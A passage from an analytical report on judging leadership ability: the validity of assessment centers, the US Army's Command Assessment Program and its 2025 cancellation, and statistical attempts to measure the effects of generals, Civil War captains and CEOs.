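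The most recent revision follows Paul Sackett's argument that earlier estimates were overcorrected for range restriction. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* that about 80 percent of validation studies test existing employees, for whom the large correction that suits studies of applicants is usually too big. The revision lowered the validity estimate for intelligence tests from .51 to .31. Murphy notes in *Interpreting validity evidence* that psychologists had accepted for almost 25 years that such tests were among the best predictors of job performance.

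The estimated validity of assessment centers fell from .37 to .29 in 2022. Overcorrection for range restriction can explain only part of the drop. Without that correction, the 1987 figure would still be about .33, so the rest must have other causes, such as newer data. A year later, Paul Sackett and colleagues raised their estimate to .33. They had first assumed a reliability of .60 for bosses' ratings, but newer research put it at .46 for ratings of managers, whom most centers assess. The correction for unreliable ratings is larger when reliability is lower, so the estimate rose without any improvement in the centers' predictions.

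In *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, Oh, Le and Roth (2023) object that range restriction can also matter in studies of existing employees. Paul Sackett and his co-authors agree, but only if the company originally hired people with a method that correlates above .70 with the one under study, and hired no more than about one applicant in ten. They find it implausible that the average study met both conditions. They are probably right about most selection methods. Assessment centers may be a partial exception because their candidates have often passed several earlier screens, so .33 could be too low.

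All these figures are easier to interpret as chances. Suppose that ratings and later performance follow a bivariate normal distribution, meaning that each forms a bell curve and they are related in the simplest way. If their correlation is r, the chance that a candidate is above the median in both is 1/4 + arcsin(r)/(2π). Half of all candidates have above-median ratings, so dividing by 1/2 gives the chance that one of these candidates also performs above the median:

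chance = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

If ratings correlate with performance at r = .28, the higher-rated of two randomly chosen candidates has about a 59 percent chance of turning out to be the better performer, compared with 50 percent if the choice were made by coin toss.

| Estimate | Corrected correlation | Chance of above-median performance |
|---|---|---|
| Gaugler and colleagues, all criteria | .37 | 62% |
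| Hermelin and colleagues | .28 | 59% |
| Paul Sackett and colleagues, 2022 | .29 | 59% |
| Paul Sackett and colleagues, 2023 | .33 | 61% |

The dispute over corrections therefore changes the answer by only about three percentage points. A company that takes only the top tenth of candidates does better, because at r = .28 each has about a 69 percent chance of performing above the median. This can be valuable to an employer filling hundreds of posts, but it is weak evidence for choosing one particular person over another.

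Centers also differ, and Paul Sackett and his co-authors estimated in 2022 that about one in ten would have a correlation below .17. Structured interviews, which resemble the one Kahneman designed for the Israeli army, have a higher average of .42 but vary even more. Interviews are also much cheaper, so a center has to offer something they can't, such as a chance to see how candidates deal with each other.

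### What the ratings measure

Pruitt's scores in the table average between 3.0 and 3.5 on the three dimensions, but between 2 and 4.3 on the four exercises. The main pattern is that she did well on written work and badly in a group. A feedback report that called problem solving her strength and influencing others her weakness would leave this out.

In 1982, Paul Sackett and George Dreher found that ratings from real assessment centers clustered by exercise rather than by the quality being rated. Ratings of different qualities in one exercise correlate more strongly than ratings of one quality in different exercises. Psychologists call this the exercise effect, and it casts doubt on whether the ratings measure the qualities they are meant to measure (their construct validity).

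Dewberry argues that newer statistics have settled the matter. He relies on four studies that used generalizability theory, a method for splitting the variation in ratings into separate sources. Between a third and a half of the variation came from some candidates doing better than others whatever the exercise or dimension. Another quarter to a third came from candidates doing better in some exercises than in others. The dimensions by themselves accounted for 1 or 2 percent.

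Careless assessors are unlikely to explain this. In one of the studies, on candidates for promotion in an American government organization, assessors who watched the same exercise largely agreed, and the reliability of the ratings was .76 with one assessor and .87 with two. The candidates performed differently from one exercise to the next, much as people in Georganas and colleagues' laboratory experiments reasoned deeply in one family of games but not in another.

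This also explains how a center can predict performance without measuring the dimensions it is meant to measure. The overall rating combines general performance with performance in several job-like situations, and both probably carry over to the job. Dewberry concludes that companies should stop reporting scores for dimensions, as the psychologist Charles Lance proposed in 2008.

Nearly all of the ten published responses to Lance disagreed, and the defenders of dimensions have some good arguments. Meriac and colleagues compare a rating from one exercise to a single test question, which nobody expects to be reliable by itself. The final rating for a dimension is more like a whole test because it combines several exercises. They found that these final ratings explained a sizeable part of job performance that intelligence and personality tests did not. In *Exercises and Dimensions are the Currency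 of Assessment Centers*, Hoffman, Melchers and colleagues (2011) replaced the usual long list of dimensions with a few broad ones. These predicted success in four samples, even after the researchers allowed for exercises and general performance. *Conceptual and Empirical Review of the Structure of Assessment Center Dimensions* also supports a short list: administrative skills, relational skills and drive.

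Dewberry replies that combining scores across exercises doesn't isolate the dimension. If Pruitt gets a high average for problem solving because her case analysis went well, that average may predict her career, but it isn't evidence that anyone measured problem solving. Dewberry's figures of 1 and 2 percent are already for scores combined across exercises.

Another defense is that a quality may appear only in some situations, as an extravert talks at a party but not at a funeral. Two of the four studies gave this some support, with particular pairings of dimension and exercise accounting for 9 and 15 percent of the variation. Dewberry suspects that this is an artifact, because most centers rate each dimension in only some of the exercises, so a good performance in one exercise raises the ratings on some dimensions and not others. If he is right, the effect should disappear when every exercise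 covers every dimension.

Dewberry has the stronger case on separate scores, although he co-wrote two of the four studies he relies on. The defenders' results make it hard to rule out that the exercises measure a few broad qualities, but they give little reason to trust a report that scores someone separately on eight or ten qualities. Adding a "strategic thinking" row to the grid would therefore achieve little if the exercises stayed the same. An employer who wants to know how candidates handle a rival needs to give them several exercises that involve one.

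It is less clear what general performance consists of. Meriac and colleagues cite an analysis in which intelligence and five personality traits together correlated .84 with the overall rating. If that is right, a company could get most of the same information from cheap written tests. But estimates of how much variation in job performance a center explains beyond such tests range from 2 to 18 percent.

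### Senior executives and strategy tasks

Most of this evidence comes from people well below the top of an organization. The four studies in Dewberry's review covered applicants for retail and customer service jobs in New Zealand, candidates for first-line supervisor in the United States, British police officers up to chief inspector, and 698 people in South-East Asia seeking promotion to senior management. Only the last group was near executive level. Gaugler and colleagues tested 20 characteristics that might affect how well a center predicts, but job seniority was not one of them.

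Senior executives are hard to study partly because there are so few of them. After twenty years, the AT&T researchers had only 16 men at the two highest levels anyone had reached. *Predicting advancement to senior management from competencies and personality data (1999)* followed 72 general managers for seven years. If a study of that size found a correlation of .17, the average that Hermelin and colleagues report before corrections, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from -.06 to .39. Researchers would need about 270 people to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a true correlation of .17 from zero, and most companies have fewer senior executives than that.

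Performance ratings, the criterion for judging these assessments, also become less reliable with seniority. The research that led Paul Sackett and his co-authors to revise their estimate put the reliability of these ratings at .46 for managers, compared with .61 for other employees. It is presumably lower still for executives, whose decisions take years to show results. *Selection tests work better than we think they do* argues that researchers handle such ratings too casually for them to be an adequate benchmark at any level.

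Direct evidence on strategy is scarcer. Dragoni and colleagues' study of 703 executives does not show whether those rated highly for strategic thinking later made better strategic decisions. Two studies in Dewberry's review included dimensions that sound closer to strategy, such as policy planning and organizational awareness, but dimensions by themselves explained almost nothing in those studies either.

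Strategic management simulations test strategic competence more directly. Typically, several teams each run an imaginary company for several simulated years. They set prices, build factories and enter markets, and each team's choices change the conditions for the others. A team could cut its prices to keep a customer and find out in the next round whether a rival had expected it. But Paul Sackett and his co-authors list average correlations with job performance for 25 selection methods, and these simulations aren't among them. The closest methods on the list are work samples and assessment centers, both at .33, and neither average is more than weak evidence about a task in which the other side adapts.

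As with free-play exercises, a company can learn little about Pruitt from one run, because her profit also depends on her teammates and rivals. The company could have her play in several groups with different teammates and ask her before each round what she expects her rivals to do. It could then compare her forecasts with what the rivals did, even in rounds her team lost.

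## How armies choose commanders

For more than forty years, the US Army chose its battalion commanders almost entirely from written files. From 2020 to 2025 it combined the files with an assessment center at Fort Knox, Kentucky, then returned to files alone. A battalion commander leads about 500 soldiers, and the choice also shapes the Army's top ranks. Colonel Everett Spain, who heads the behavioral sciences and leadership department at West Point, wrote for the Modern War Institute in January 2020 that close to 90 percent of generals had once commanded a battalion. An officer the Army passes over at this stage will probably never run a campaign, even if she would have been good at it.

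### The file and the board

Until 1975, brigade and division commanders in the U.S. Army picked their own battalion commanders, a system Everett Spain calls nepotistic. *Battalion Commanders Are the Seed Corn of the Army* (McConville and McGee, 2019) describes how the Army replaced it with a central selection board, a panel of senior officers who rank candidates from their files.

The file consists mainly of evaluation reports, which an officer's superiors usually write once a year. GAO's *Military Officer Performance* (2024) explains how they work. For officers up to lieutenant colonel, the immediate boss, called the rater, ticks one of four boxes, from "excels" to "unsatisfactory," and adds comments. A more senior officer then ticks a box for potential and writes comments for future boards.

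To limit inflated ratings, the Army lets each rater give the top rating to at most half of the officers of any one rank over the rater's career. A colonel with four outstanding majors may therefore have to give some of them a lower rating. He may also give a lower rating to a major who is about to retire and save the top one for an officer whose career still depends on it. Army officers described both problems to GAO. The US government bars such caps for its civilian employees, on the grounds that ratings should compare people with a standard rather than with each other.

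Each year the board considered about 1,900 eligible lieutenant colonels for about 450 posts. According to Spain's *Reinventing the Leader Selection Process* (2020), several senior officers scored each file, and a review took about 90 seconds. The scores produced a ranking called the order of merit list. Officers at the top, called principals, got commands, and the alternates below them waited in case a place opened. A former officer complained in Task & Purpose's *Army axes promotion boards that weighed opinions of peers, subordinates for commanders* that the comments that mattered most averaged 18 words per report, or about 90 words across five reports.

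Evaluation reports give raters little space, so they use coded phrases. GAO interviewed 19 officers from across the services who had sat on promotion boards, which decide on rank rather than command but also rely on evaluation reports. Sixteen knew of phrases, such as "future general", that raters use to recommend an officer strongly, and board members treated the absence of such a phrase as a warning. They had learned the code through experience, without training. All 19 thought they had received enough information, though several would have liked to see the opinions of peers and subordinates too.

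A top box by itself is weak evidence. If every rater had decided by coin toss, about 19 percent of officers would still have the top box in at least four of their last five reports. Among 1,900 candidates, that is about 360 people, nearly enough to fill the commands. Real raters know their officers, but a board member with 90 seconds can't easily tell whether a series of top boxes reflects good work or generous bosses.

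The file's main strength for judging strategic competence is the time it covers. Five reports describe several years of real work, often under different bosses, while an assessment center lasts a few days. Suppose the commander with two valleys to defend is still a major, planning operations for a battalion at Fort Irwin. Her boss watches her work out which valley the enemy will expect her battalion to defend. He can put this in her report, and if three bosses in a row write something similar, a board has good reason to believe them. But in 18 words he is more likely to write that she is the best of his eight majors and a future general. The board then knows that she impressed him, but not whether it was by outthinking the enemy or by keeping the trucks running.

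An officer's superiors see only how she behaves toward them, so an officer who is charming to superiors and cruel to subordinates can still receive excellent performance reports. In a survey of 22,000 soldiers in 2009 and 2010, a fifth said they were serving under a toxic leader.

### Four days at Fort Knox

General James McConville, who became the Army's chief of staff in 2019, wanted more evidence about each candidate for command. After two trial runs that summer, the Army put 750 lieutenant colonels through a four-day Battalion Commander Assessment Program in January and February 2020. It later added versions for colonels and sergeants major and grouped them all under the name Command Assessment Program.

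The Army still used personnel files to decide which officers to invite to its Command Assessment Program. In the first year, it invited those whom a board had rated highest. By 2023, an algorithm used the files to recommend which lieutenant colonels to invite, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Command Assessment Program 'turning heads' in fourth year of leadership selections*.

Before the candidates arrived, the organizers emailed a ten-minute survey to officers who had worked beside or under them. In the pilot programs, the Army's personnel office identified these officers so that candidates could not just nominate their friends. The main question was whether the candidate should command a battalion. In 2020, more than 65 percent replied, compared with less than 15 percent for a typical Army survey. The great majority of candidates had the support of most of their colleagues.

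During the first three days, candidates took a fitness test, wrote an argumentative essay and took tests of cognitive ability and personality. A psychologist interviewed each candidate individually. Candidates also worked through an outdoor obstacle course in small groups. *Army launches new Battalion Commander Assessment Program* (2020) describes one group at Fort Knox that failed to get past an obstacle called "Out Like Flint" in the time allowed, using a ladder, a pipe and some rope. The exercise is much like Kahneman's telephone-pole test, but it was only one of many events in the assessment.

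On the fourth day, a panel interviewed each candidate for 30 minutes. Three generals and two senior colonels voted. A sergeant major, a psychologist and a moderator took part without a vote.

A black curtain hid candidates from the panel, and candidates were not allowed to mention specific jobs or places they had served. The panel could still hear accents and usually tell men from women, but in a test the sergeants major mistook half of the minority candidates for white. Panelists who recognized a candidate had to step aside, which happened five times. Every candidate waited 30 seconds before answering a question, so that people who think aloud had no advantage over people who think before speaking.

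Other precautions dealt with the panelists' judgment. The panelists trained by scoring mock candidates, some strong and some weak, against a written description of each score. The psychologist on the panel had not met the candidate and passed on what junior colleagues had found. The panelists first took a trial vote that only the moderator could see. If two of them differed widely, the moderator asked both for their reasons, starting with the junior one so that rank carried less weight. The final vote was secret. Much of this resembles the scoring system that Kahneman designed for Israeli recruits.

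However, anonymity made candidates' stories hard to check. A candidate could describe how she had once deceived an opposing force, but the panel could not ask where this happened or what her job had been. Panelists were also supposed to avoid hypothetical questions, so they could not ask what she would do if the enemy changed its plan.

The program gave strategic ability modest weight. *The Command Assessment Program Decoded* (Byerly, 2025) lists the weights the Army published in January 2025. For colonels, the file counted for half of the final score and "strategic potential" for 10 percent, the same as physical fitness. For lieutenant colonels, the file counted for 40 percent. Spain lists cognitive ability, creative thinking and "strategic temperament" among the qualities the pilot programs explored, but none of the events he describes had an opponent who adapts. The score for strategic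 potential therefore probably measured intelligence and outlook more than strategic competence. The British staff course that Watts described provides far better evidence, but it is practical only for a few dozen people at a time.

### How far the rankings moved

The pilot assessments tested infantry and armor officers from the list of alternates. Of the 26 who were available, eight either failed the assessment or withdrew after hearing about it. Some of those who failed were unfit or overweight, and others showed signs of toxic behavior or fell short on the cognitive tests. One officer whom the board had ranked last out of 30 came first in the assessment. Participants moved an average of eight places up or down from the board's ranking.

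McConville and McGee took these numbers as a sign of the program's potential value. But when somebody shuffles n names at random, the average move is

(n² - 1) / (3n)

which for the 23 alternates who took part is about 7.7 places. The new ranking apparently had almost nothing to do with the board's. Perhaps the assessors had found something important that files miss, or perhaps one of the rankings, or both, was mostly noise. The alternates had also finished fairly close together in the first place, since the best files had already earned their owners a command, so the board's order among them may never have meant much. McConville and McGee were frank about this. Asked whether they had the program right, they answered that "we do not know."

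The first full program produced 436 new commanders, 150 of whom would not have been chosen on their files alone. That is a large change. If the Army had chosen 436 of the 750 candidates at random, about 180 would have been such officers. Here too, every candidate already had a good file, so small differences between files could not matter much.

The panels also judged that 25 officers whose files would have earned them a command were not ready for one, in many cases because of strong and consistent evidence of toxicity. Spain, who advised the program's designers and moderated one of the panels, emphasizes this result, and it is the most persuasive one. The people an officer bullies know about it even when the officer's boss misses it for years. If the panels were right about only half of these officers, they spared about 6,000 soldiers a bad commander. The assessments cost $2.5 million, or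 about $3,300 per candidate, not counting the time of the candidates and the 72 generals on the panels.

### Whether the chosen officers commanded better

These numbers show that the program changed who was selected, but not whether the new commanders were better. The U.S. Army has reported that the officers it selected through the program were, on average, more cognitively capable, fitter, more self-aware and better at writing and speaking than those whom the board alone would have chosen. They were also less likely to show harmful leadership behavior. But the program had picked them partly for high scores on these qualities, so such differences would be expected even if the officers were no better at commanding.

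In exit surveys, 96 percent of candidates and 95 percent of panelists called the program a better way to select commanders. After the candidates had learned their results, 97 percent wanted it to continue. Their approval matters because officers are more likely to accept a decision they consider fair, but it is weak evidence that the program chooses better commanders, since Kahneman's assessors had also felt sure of their method.

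Spain wrote in 2020 that the Army would know in a few years which of the new commanders had succeeded. Because it had recorded every panelist's vote, it could also find out which panelists had judged the candidates well. The commanders' next evaluation reports would be a poor measure of success, because the program was meant to catch what such reports miss. Surveys of the commanders' soldiers would be better, as would the share of good captains who stay in the Army.

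The rejected officers never got a battalion, so no later result can show how they would have led one. A study could usefully compare the 150 officers who made the list because of the assessment with the 286 who would have made it anyway. If the 150 did just as well, selection by file had been excluding good commanders.

Failures of command are harder to study because they are rare. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the Army removes 3 percent of battalion commanders for bad leadership and the program halves that rate. Researchers would need about 1,500 commanders from each system, more than three years' worth, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A better-controlled test would fill some commands each year from the file ranking alone, but it would be hard to justify putting 500 soldiers under someone a panel considered toxic.

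Assessment centers generally predict performance modestly, so this one probably added something. The files had received little more scrutiny than the assessment center. According to GAO, the Army last evaluated its system of evaluation reports in 2014, and in 2024 it had no plan to do so regularly.

### The Hamilton case and the cancellation

The program's worst publicity came from the case of General Charles Hamilton, the head of Army Materiel Command. An Army investigation found that he had tried to use his authority to get a subordinate selected for battalion command. According to Kime's *In Her Final Days in Office, Army Secretary Formally Establishes Service's Command Review Program* (2025), Hamilton arranged a second evaluation for the officer after she failed the first, and she failed again. Her name still went onto a list of eligible candidates. The Army removed it after Military.com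 reported on the case in March 2024, and Army Secretary Christine Wormuth relieved Hamilton of his post that December.

An Army spokeswoman said in Task & Purpose's *Army program that includes peer reviews ahead of command selection is now permanent* that the process had withstood the attempted interference. The assessors did withstand it, since the officer failed twice. But the curtain in the interview room has no effect on what happens after the vote, and she stayed on the list until journalists asked about her.

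A selection method can only choose among officers who apply, and 54 percent of eligible officers chose not to compete for battalion command in 2024. The average since 2019 had been about 40 percent. The program had been running since 2020, so it can't easily explain the increase. When the Army surveyed the officers who stayed out, they mostly gave personal and family reasons, such as being able to retire or wanting to keep their families in one place.

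On January 16, 2025, days before the end of the Biden administration, the Army published a directive that made the Command Assessment Program permanent. The directive also ordered a review of the program's effects on retention, according to the U.S. Army's *Army publishes directive establishing the Command Assessment Program* (2025). Wormuth's successor, Dan Driscoll, soon withdrew the permanent status. He wanted to know whether the program tested for qualities that promote "lethality" and "meritocracy," according to Task & Purpose's *Army will review selection boards that choose leaders for command*. By early September the Army had canceled the program and returned to boards that read files. Officials gave little explanation beyond citing a Pentagon order to review evaluations and promotions.

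Army Times' *Army cancels Biden-era promotion program aimed at eliminating bias* (2025) described the program as relying heavily on peer evaluations. In the published weights, the opinions of peers and subordinates made up only 5 percent of the final score, but they may have had more influence than that because panelists read them before deciding who was ready for command at all. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded to the cancellation with "Good riddance," as quoted by Fox News, and promised that promotions would depend only on merit and performance.

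Byerly, who went through the program in 2020 and supports it, remembers colleagues who felt blindsided by the change. They had spent 16 years doing what they thought the Army wanted from a future battalion commander, and the Army changed the standard just before their turn.

The defenders answer that a strong record is only the entry requirement. Army Times' *Defending the Army's Command Assessment Program* (2025) argues that the Army has more officers with strong records than commands to fill, so it must look for what the records leave out, such as whether an officer impresses superiors but mistreats subordinates. The article also points out that the program began under the first Trump administration.

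Both sides want promotion on merit but disagree about what counts as evidence of it. The program's defenders have the better argument on toxic leaders, because a file contains nothing from the people who know most about such leaders. Neither side has a strong argument about strategic ability, because the files hardly describe it and the program barely tested it.

The Army has said that its boards will ignore earlier results from the program. This may waste information useful for selection, but it also creates an opportunity for research. Some officers whom the panels rated poorly will now get battalions based on their files, and the scores won't affect the decision, as with AT&T's first center. In a few years, the Army could compare the old scores with how these officers led.

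### The new evaluation for future generals

As scheduled, the Army went back to choosing commanders from their files. On January 12, 2026, the chief of staff approved the ranked lists of colonels and lieutenant colonels for fiscal 2027, apparently the first since the program ended, according to the Army personnel message *MILPER Number: 26-009* (2026).

A place on a promotion board's list does not guarantee promotion to general. NPR's *Defense Secretary Hegseth intervened to stop promotions of Black and female officers* (2026) confirmed through an unnamed official that Hegseth had stopped the promotion of four Army officers on track to become one-star generals, two Black men and two women. In a July letter from the Office of Rep. Cisneros (2026), 15 members of Congress wrote that he had removed or blocked 22 prospective one-star officers across the services within a year, and that neither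 Congress nor the public had received an explanation.

In May, Hegseth ordered the services to consider "joint warfighting ability" in promotions, but his memo did not define the term, Task & Purpose noted. Eight days later, the Pentagon's undersecretary for personnel, Anthony Tata, set up a team to develop a Joint Warfighting Evaluation, a test of officers' analysis, communication and decision-making. The team's chairman, the former Marine lieutenant colonel Stuart Scheller, wanted objective markers of merit and said the best officers should "demonstrate their ability to solve a military problem," Task & Purpose reported. Members of Congress asked what authority allowed Scheller, who had never been a general, to lead the design of a test for choosing generals, and what say serving generals would have in it.

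On September 22, Hegseth announced the result, now called the Joint Warfighter Evaluation. According to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon adds new 'warfighter' evaluation for officers seeking first star*, colonels and Navy captains up for their first star will have to plan, decide and lead under simulated combat conditions. The evaluation supplements the existing boards.

In principle, this is closer to strategic competence than anything in the files or at Fort Knox. It also has the same problems as wargames and exercises, including strict umpires and candidates who learn about the scenario from earlier candidates. How well it works will depend largely on whether someone plays the enemy and is free to react.

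## Judging commanders and chief executives by their results

Armies and companies often judge leaders by what happened while they were in charge. Generals who win battles get larger armies, and chief executives whose companies prosper get bonuses and better job offers. Results are attractive evidence because they come from a real contest and, unlike an evaluation report, do not depend on one superior's opinion. But it is hard to decide how much of a result to credit to one person.

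Every such judgment relies on a simple model, whether or not anyone writes it down:

result = leader + organization + circumstances + chance

When the brigade commander with two valleys to defend wins her battle, she contributes her choice of valley, her deception and her changes to the plan. The organization contributes the training, equipment and staff she inherited. Circumstances, such as the terrain and the size of the enemy force, would have affected any commander in her place. The rest is chance, such as a shell missing her radio truck.

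The model is only approximate because its parts don't simply add up. A daring commander may do very well with a well-trained brigade and very badly with an inexperienced one. Researchers still use the model because it lets them estimate a leader effect, the part of the variation in results that they can statistically attribute to who was in charge.

### What changes of command reveal

If a battalion has the same commander throughout the available records, researchers cannot separate the commander's effect on results from the battalion's. To do that, they need leaders who change posts. Suppose Adams and Baker each command a battalion and swap after a year. The table shows invented scores from a yearly exercise.

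| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| First Battalion | 70 (Adams) | 62 (Baker) |
| Second Battalion | 50 (Baker) | 58 (Adams) |

After the first year, the 20-point gap could be due entirely to the commanders or entirely to the battalions. After the swap, we can see that each battalion scores 8 points more under Adams and each commander scores 12 points more with First Battalion, so the commander accounts for 8 points of the gap and the battalion for 12. If the second exercise had been 5 points harder for everyone, these differences would still have averaged 8 and 12.

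Perfect swaps are rare, but researchers can also compare commanders through a chain of moves between units. If Adams later commands Third Battalion, researchers can compare her with everyone else who has led it and, through the other units those people have led, with commanders who never led the same unit as she did.

Leaders don't change jobs at random, which weakens this evidence. A company's directors often look for a new chief executive after a terrible year. If the terrible year was partly bad luck, profits will probably recover whoever takes over, and the newcomer will get the credit. *Do CEOs actually matter?* (Diamond, 2026) points out that researchers cannot move CEOs between companies as they would in an experiment, so they have to study the moves that occur. These studies have disagreed. *Good and Bad CEOs* (Jenter, Matveyev and Roth, 2023) recounts that Bertrand and Schoar found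 large effects in 2003 by following executives who switched companies, but three other economists could not reproduce the result in a larger sample ten years later.

In a laboratory, researchers can assign leaders to teams at random. Stehlík (2025), in *Novel way to measure leadership skills via causal inference (and AI)?*, describes two studies by Weidmann and colleagues that put each manager in charge of several randomly chosen teams. The researchers had measured everyone's intelligence and skill at the task, so they could predict how well each team should do. A manager whose teams repeatedly do better than predicted is probably improving their performance. An army could use this method in short staff exercises, but it can't reassign generals at random during a war.

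### Ranking generals by battles won

In a 2017 article called *Napoleon was the Best General Ever, and the Math Proves it*, Ethan Arsht used a statistic from baseball to try to determine who was the best general. Baseball analysts calculate a player's wins above replacement, which is how many more games a team won with him than it would have won with an ordinary substitute. Arsht took data on 3,580 battles and 6,619 generals from Wikipedia. He used the sizes of the two armies to estimate an average general's chance of winning each battle, and credited the actual general with the difference between that chance and the result. If an average general had a 30 percent chance of winning, the actual general scored 0.7 for a win and -0.3 for a loss.

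Arsht added up these credits over each career, and Napoleon, with 43 battles, had the highest total by a wide margin. Alexander the Great won all nine of his battles in the data but had a much lower total.

Adding up a general's wins above those expected of a substitute rewards generals for fighting often. Suppose a substitute would win every battle half the time. A general who wins 24 battles out of 40 gains 0.1 per battle on average and 4 in total. A general who wins seven out of seven gains 0.5 per battle but only 3.5 in total. The total measures how much someone contributed over a career, which makes sense in baseball, where a team benefits from a good player in every game he plays. But an army choosing a commander wants to know how good each candidate is.

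Dividing by the number of battles creates the opposite problem. With so many generals and so few battles, most of them fought only once or twice, and everyone who won a single battle against even odds would tie for first place with the general who won seven. A better method pulls each average toward zero, and pulls harder when there are fewer battles:

estimate = average gain × battles / (battles + k)

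k is larger when luck matters more and generals differ less. If k is 10, the estimate is about 0.05 for the general with one victory, 0.08 for the one with 24 wins out of 40, and 0.21 for the one with seven straight wins. Choosing k well requires knowing how much generals differ, which is the question in dispute.

The adjustment for army size is a weaker part of the ranking than the addition. Old chronicles often exaggerate the enemy's numbers, and two armies of equal size may differ greatly in training, weapons and supplies. Worse, a general's skill partly determines how many soldiers face each other on the battlefield, so adjusting for the numbers removes part of that skill from the ranking. If the brigade commander tricks her enemy into sending half his tanks up the wrong valley, she will meet the other half at favorable odds. Under a formula that takes those odds as given, her victory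 will count as one that almost anyone could have won, and she will get less credit than if her deception had failed and she had won anyway.

Generals can also choose whether to fight. A general who declines a battle he would probably lose, or who gets what he wants by threatening one, gets no credit in a count of battles. Such a count therefore leaves out much of strategic competence, which includes choosing the right moment to fight and settling when that is better.

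### Nolan's argument and the case for great generals

In *Do Generals Matter?*, Nolan (2019), a military historian at Boston University, accepts that a superior general may win a battle or even a campaign, but argues that such victories rarely decide long wars between major powers. Napoleon won most of his battles, including Austerlitz, but lost his empire. Hannibal destroyed a Roman army at Cannae, and Germany won repeatedly between 1939 and 1941, but both went on to lose.

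Nolan concludes that "there are no geniuses in modern war". In his account, the winners were usually the states that could absorb early defeats, raise new armies, find allies and keep their people willing to fight, as Rome did against Carthage and Russia did in 1812. Attrition, the gradual wearing down of the enemy's soldiers and resources, decided more wars than clever maneuvers did. He thinks historians have overlooked this because battles are more exciting.

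The opposing view is much older. Napoleon said that studying the campaigns of history's great captains was the only way to become one. In the 19th century Thomas Carlyle extended the idea beyond war, writing that the history of the world "is but the biography of great men".

The case that generals matter is stronger than Nolan allows. His examples show that brilliance in battle was not enough to win a war against a stronger coalition, but they don't show how much difference it made, because that depends on what an ordinary general would have achieved with the same army. If France would have lost in three years under an average general but held out for many more under Napoleon, he mattered a great deal even though France lost. Nolan also writes that defenders who accepted a long war won far more often than aggressors who relied on a quick one, but he gives no count of wars to support this.

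Nolan is more convincing about which skill matters. He praises "wiser leaders" who kept their armies behind walls and rivers and let the attacker exhaust himself. These leaders chose ends, means and timing against an adversary, which is strategic competence as this report defines it. His evidence therefore counts against treating battlefield brilliance as a substitute for strategy, but it is compatible with some leaders being much better strategists than others. It is also a reason not to read too much into Arsht's ranking, since a general can win many battles in a war he should never have started.

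### Captains in the Union Army

The best evidence that individual officers affect results comes from much lower in the hierarchy. *Frontline Leadership* (Ferrara, Dippel and Heblich, 2025) uses records of 2.2 million Union Army soldiers in the American Civil War to track desertions in every company week by week. Each company had about 100 men and was led by a captain.

Desertion was a real test of a captain because he could do little to prevent it by force. About 220,000 Union soldiers deserted during the war, and the army executed only 147 of them. Soldiers left because of poor food, late pay or homesickness, or because they saw a chance to go.

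Ferrara and colleagues estimated each captain's quality from the weeks without fighting. A captain scored well if fewer of his men deserted than his company's characteristics would predict. They then tested whether the score predicted desertions in 19 of the largest battles of the war. On the day of a battle and the two days after it, desertions rose by 2.5 percent in companies with better-than-median captains and by 4.3 percent in the others. On the main day of a battle, a soldier's chance of deserting averaged 3.9 percent, and having a captain who was one standard deviation better reduced it by 1.6 percentage points.

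Scoring captains on quiet weeks to predict what happens in battles avoids circularity, because the score doesn't include the events it is supposed to explain. There was also no sign that good captains had simply received loyal companies, since a captain's score was unrelated to how many men had deserted under the previous captain or to how good that captain had been.

They also studied companies whose captains died in battle. These deaths changed a company's leadership almost at random, though captains who were better at keeping men in the ranks were somewhat more likely to die, apparently because they led from the front. When a captain died and a better one replaced him, desertions in the company's next battle fell by about 7 percent.

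The researchers also tested whether soldiers under better captains were less likely to run because those captains kept them away from danger. They digitized 125 battle maps and measured how far each unit stood from the nearest enemy. Companies with better captains stood no farther away, and more of their soldiers died in battle.

The captains improved with practice, mostly in their first few months, but the improvement was small compared with the differences between them. The better captains had better-paid occupations than the others after the war, but not before it. But the army was no more likely to promote them. If that is right, the army observed thousands of officers in combat over four years and did not reward a difference that researchers could later find in its own records.

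The study measures how well a captain held his company together. It doesn't measure whether his company outwitted anyone, and a captain in a battle line had little say over where or why his men fought. A captain could score at the top and still march his men into an ambush that a better tactician would have noticed. The captain's effect was also unusually easy to measure, because desertions happened often, clerks recorded them for every company, and the captain dealt with his men directly. An army commander's effect is harder to measure, because strategic decisions are few, take months to show results, and are carried out by thousands of people.

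### The share of profits attributed to chief executives

Companies report their profits every year and change their leaders fairly often, so researchers have studied chief executives more than any other leaders. They usually measure performance by return on assets, which is a company's yearly profit as a percentage of the value of everything it owns. The CEO effect is the share of the variation in return on assets that researchers can attribute to who was chief executive.

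The traditional method is variance decomposition. A researcher collects several thousand yearly company results and calculates how much of the variation the year alone explains, since most companies do badly in a recession. She then adds the industry, the company and finally the CEO, and credits each with the additional variation it explains. In one typical study from 2007, the year explained 3.6 percent, the industry 11.8 percent, the company 19.1 percent and the CEO 13.4 percent. The other 52.1 percent was unexplained. *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance* (Quigley and Graffin, 2016) reports that most estimates of the CEO's share are near 15 percent.

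The order in which the factors are entered greatly affects the results. When Quigley and Graffin entered the CEO first, the CEO's share rose from 18.0 to 52.8 percent. Knowing who the CEO is also tells you which company it is, so the analysis assigns whatever the two factors explain in common to the one entered first.

A CEO effect of 15 percent depends on how much CEOs differ and how much everything else varies, so it doesn't mean that a CEO controls 15 percent of profits. If every company chose equally brilliant CEOs, the effect would be zero, even though replacing one of them with a randomly chosen person might ruin the company. This is a form of range restriction. Diamond overlooks it when he writes that without a CEO effect, companies could leave the job to coin tosses. He cites Alison Mackey's much higher estimate of 29 percent, but she studied only CEOs who had headed more than one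 company, and people whom a second company wants to hire may not be typical.

The CEO's share of the variation in company results also changes with circumstances. Kleindienst, Haj Youssef and colleagues (2024), in *Does the CEO effect differ in times of crisis?*, examined more than 23,000 yearly results of American companies from 2003 to 2017. During the financial crisis, the CEO's share fell for accounting profits and rose for a measure based on stock prices. Both then returned toward their earlier levels, and Chinese companies showed a similar pattern. The researchers attribute this to executives having less money to spend and fewer choices to make in a crisis. The pattern is unlikely to mean that CEOs became worse at producing accounting profits and better at raising stock prices for two years.

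### How luck can look like leadership

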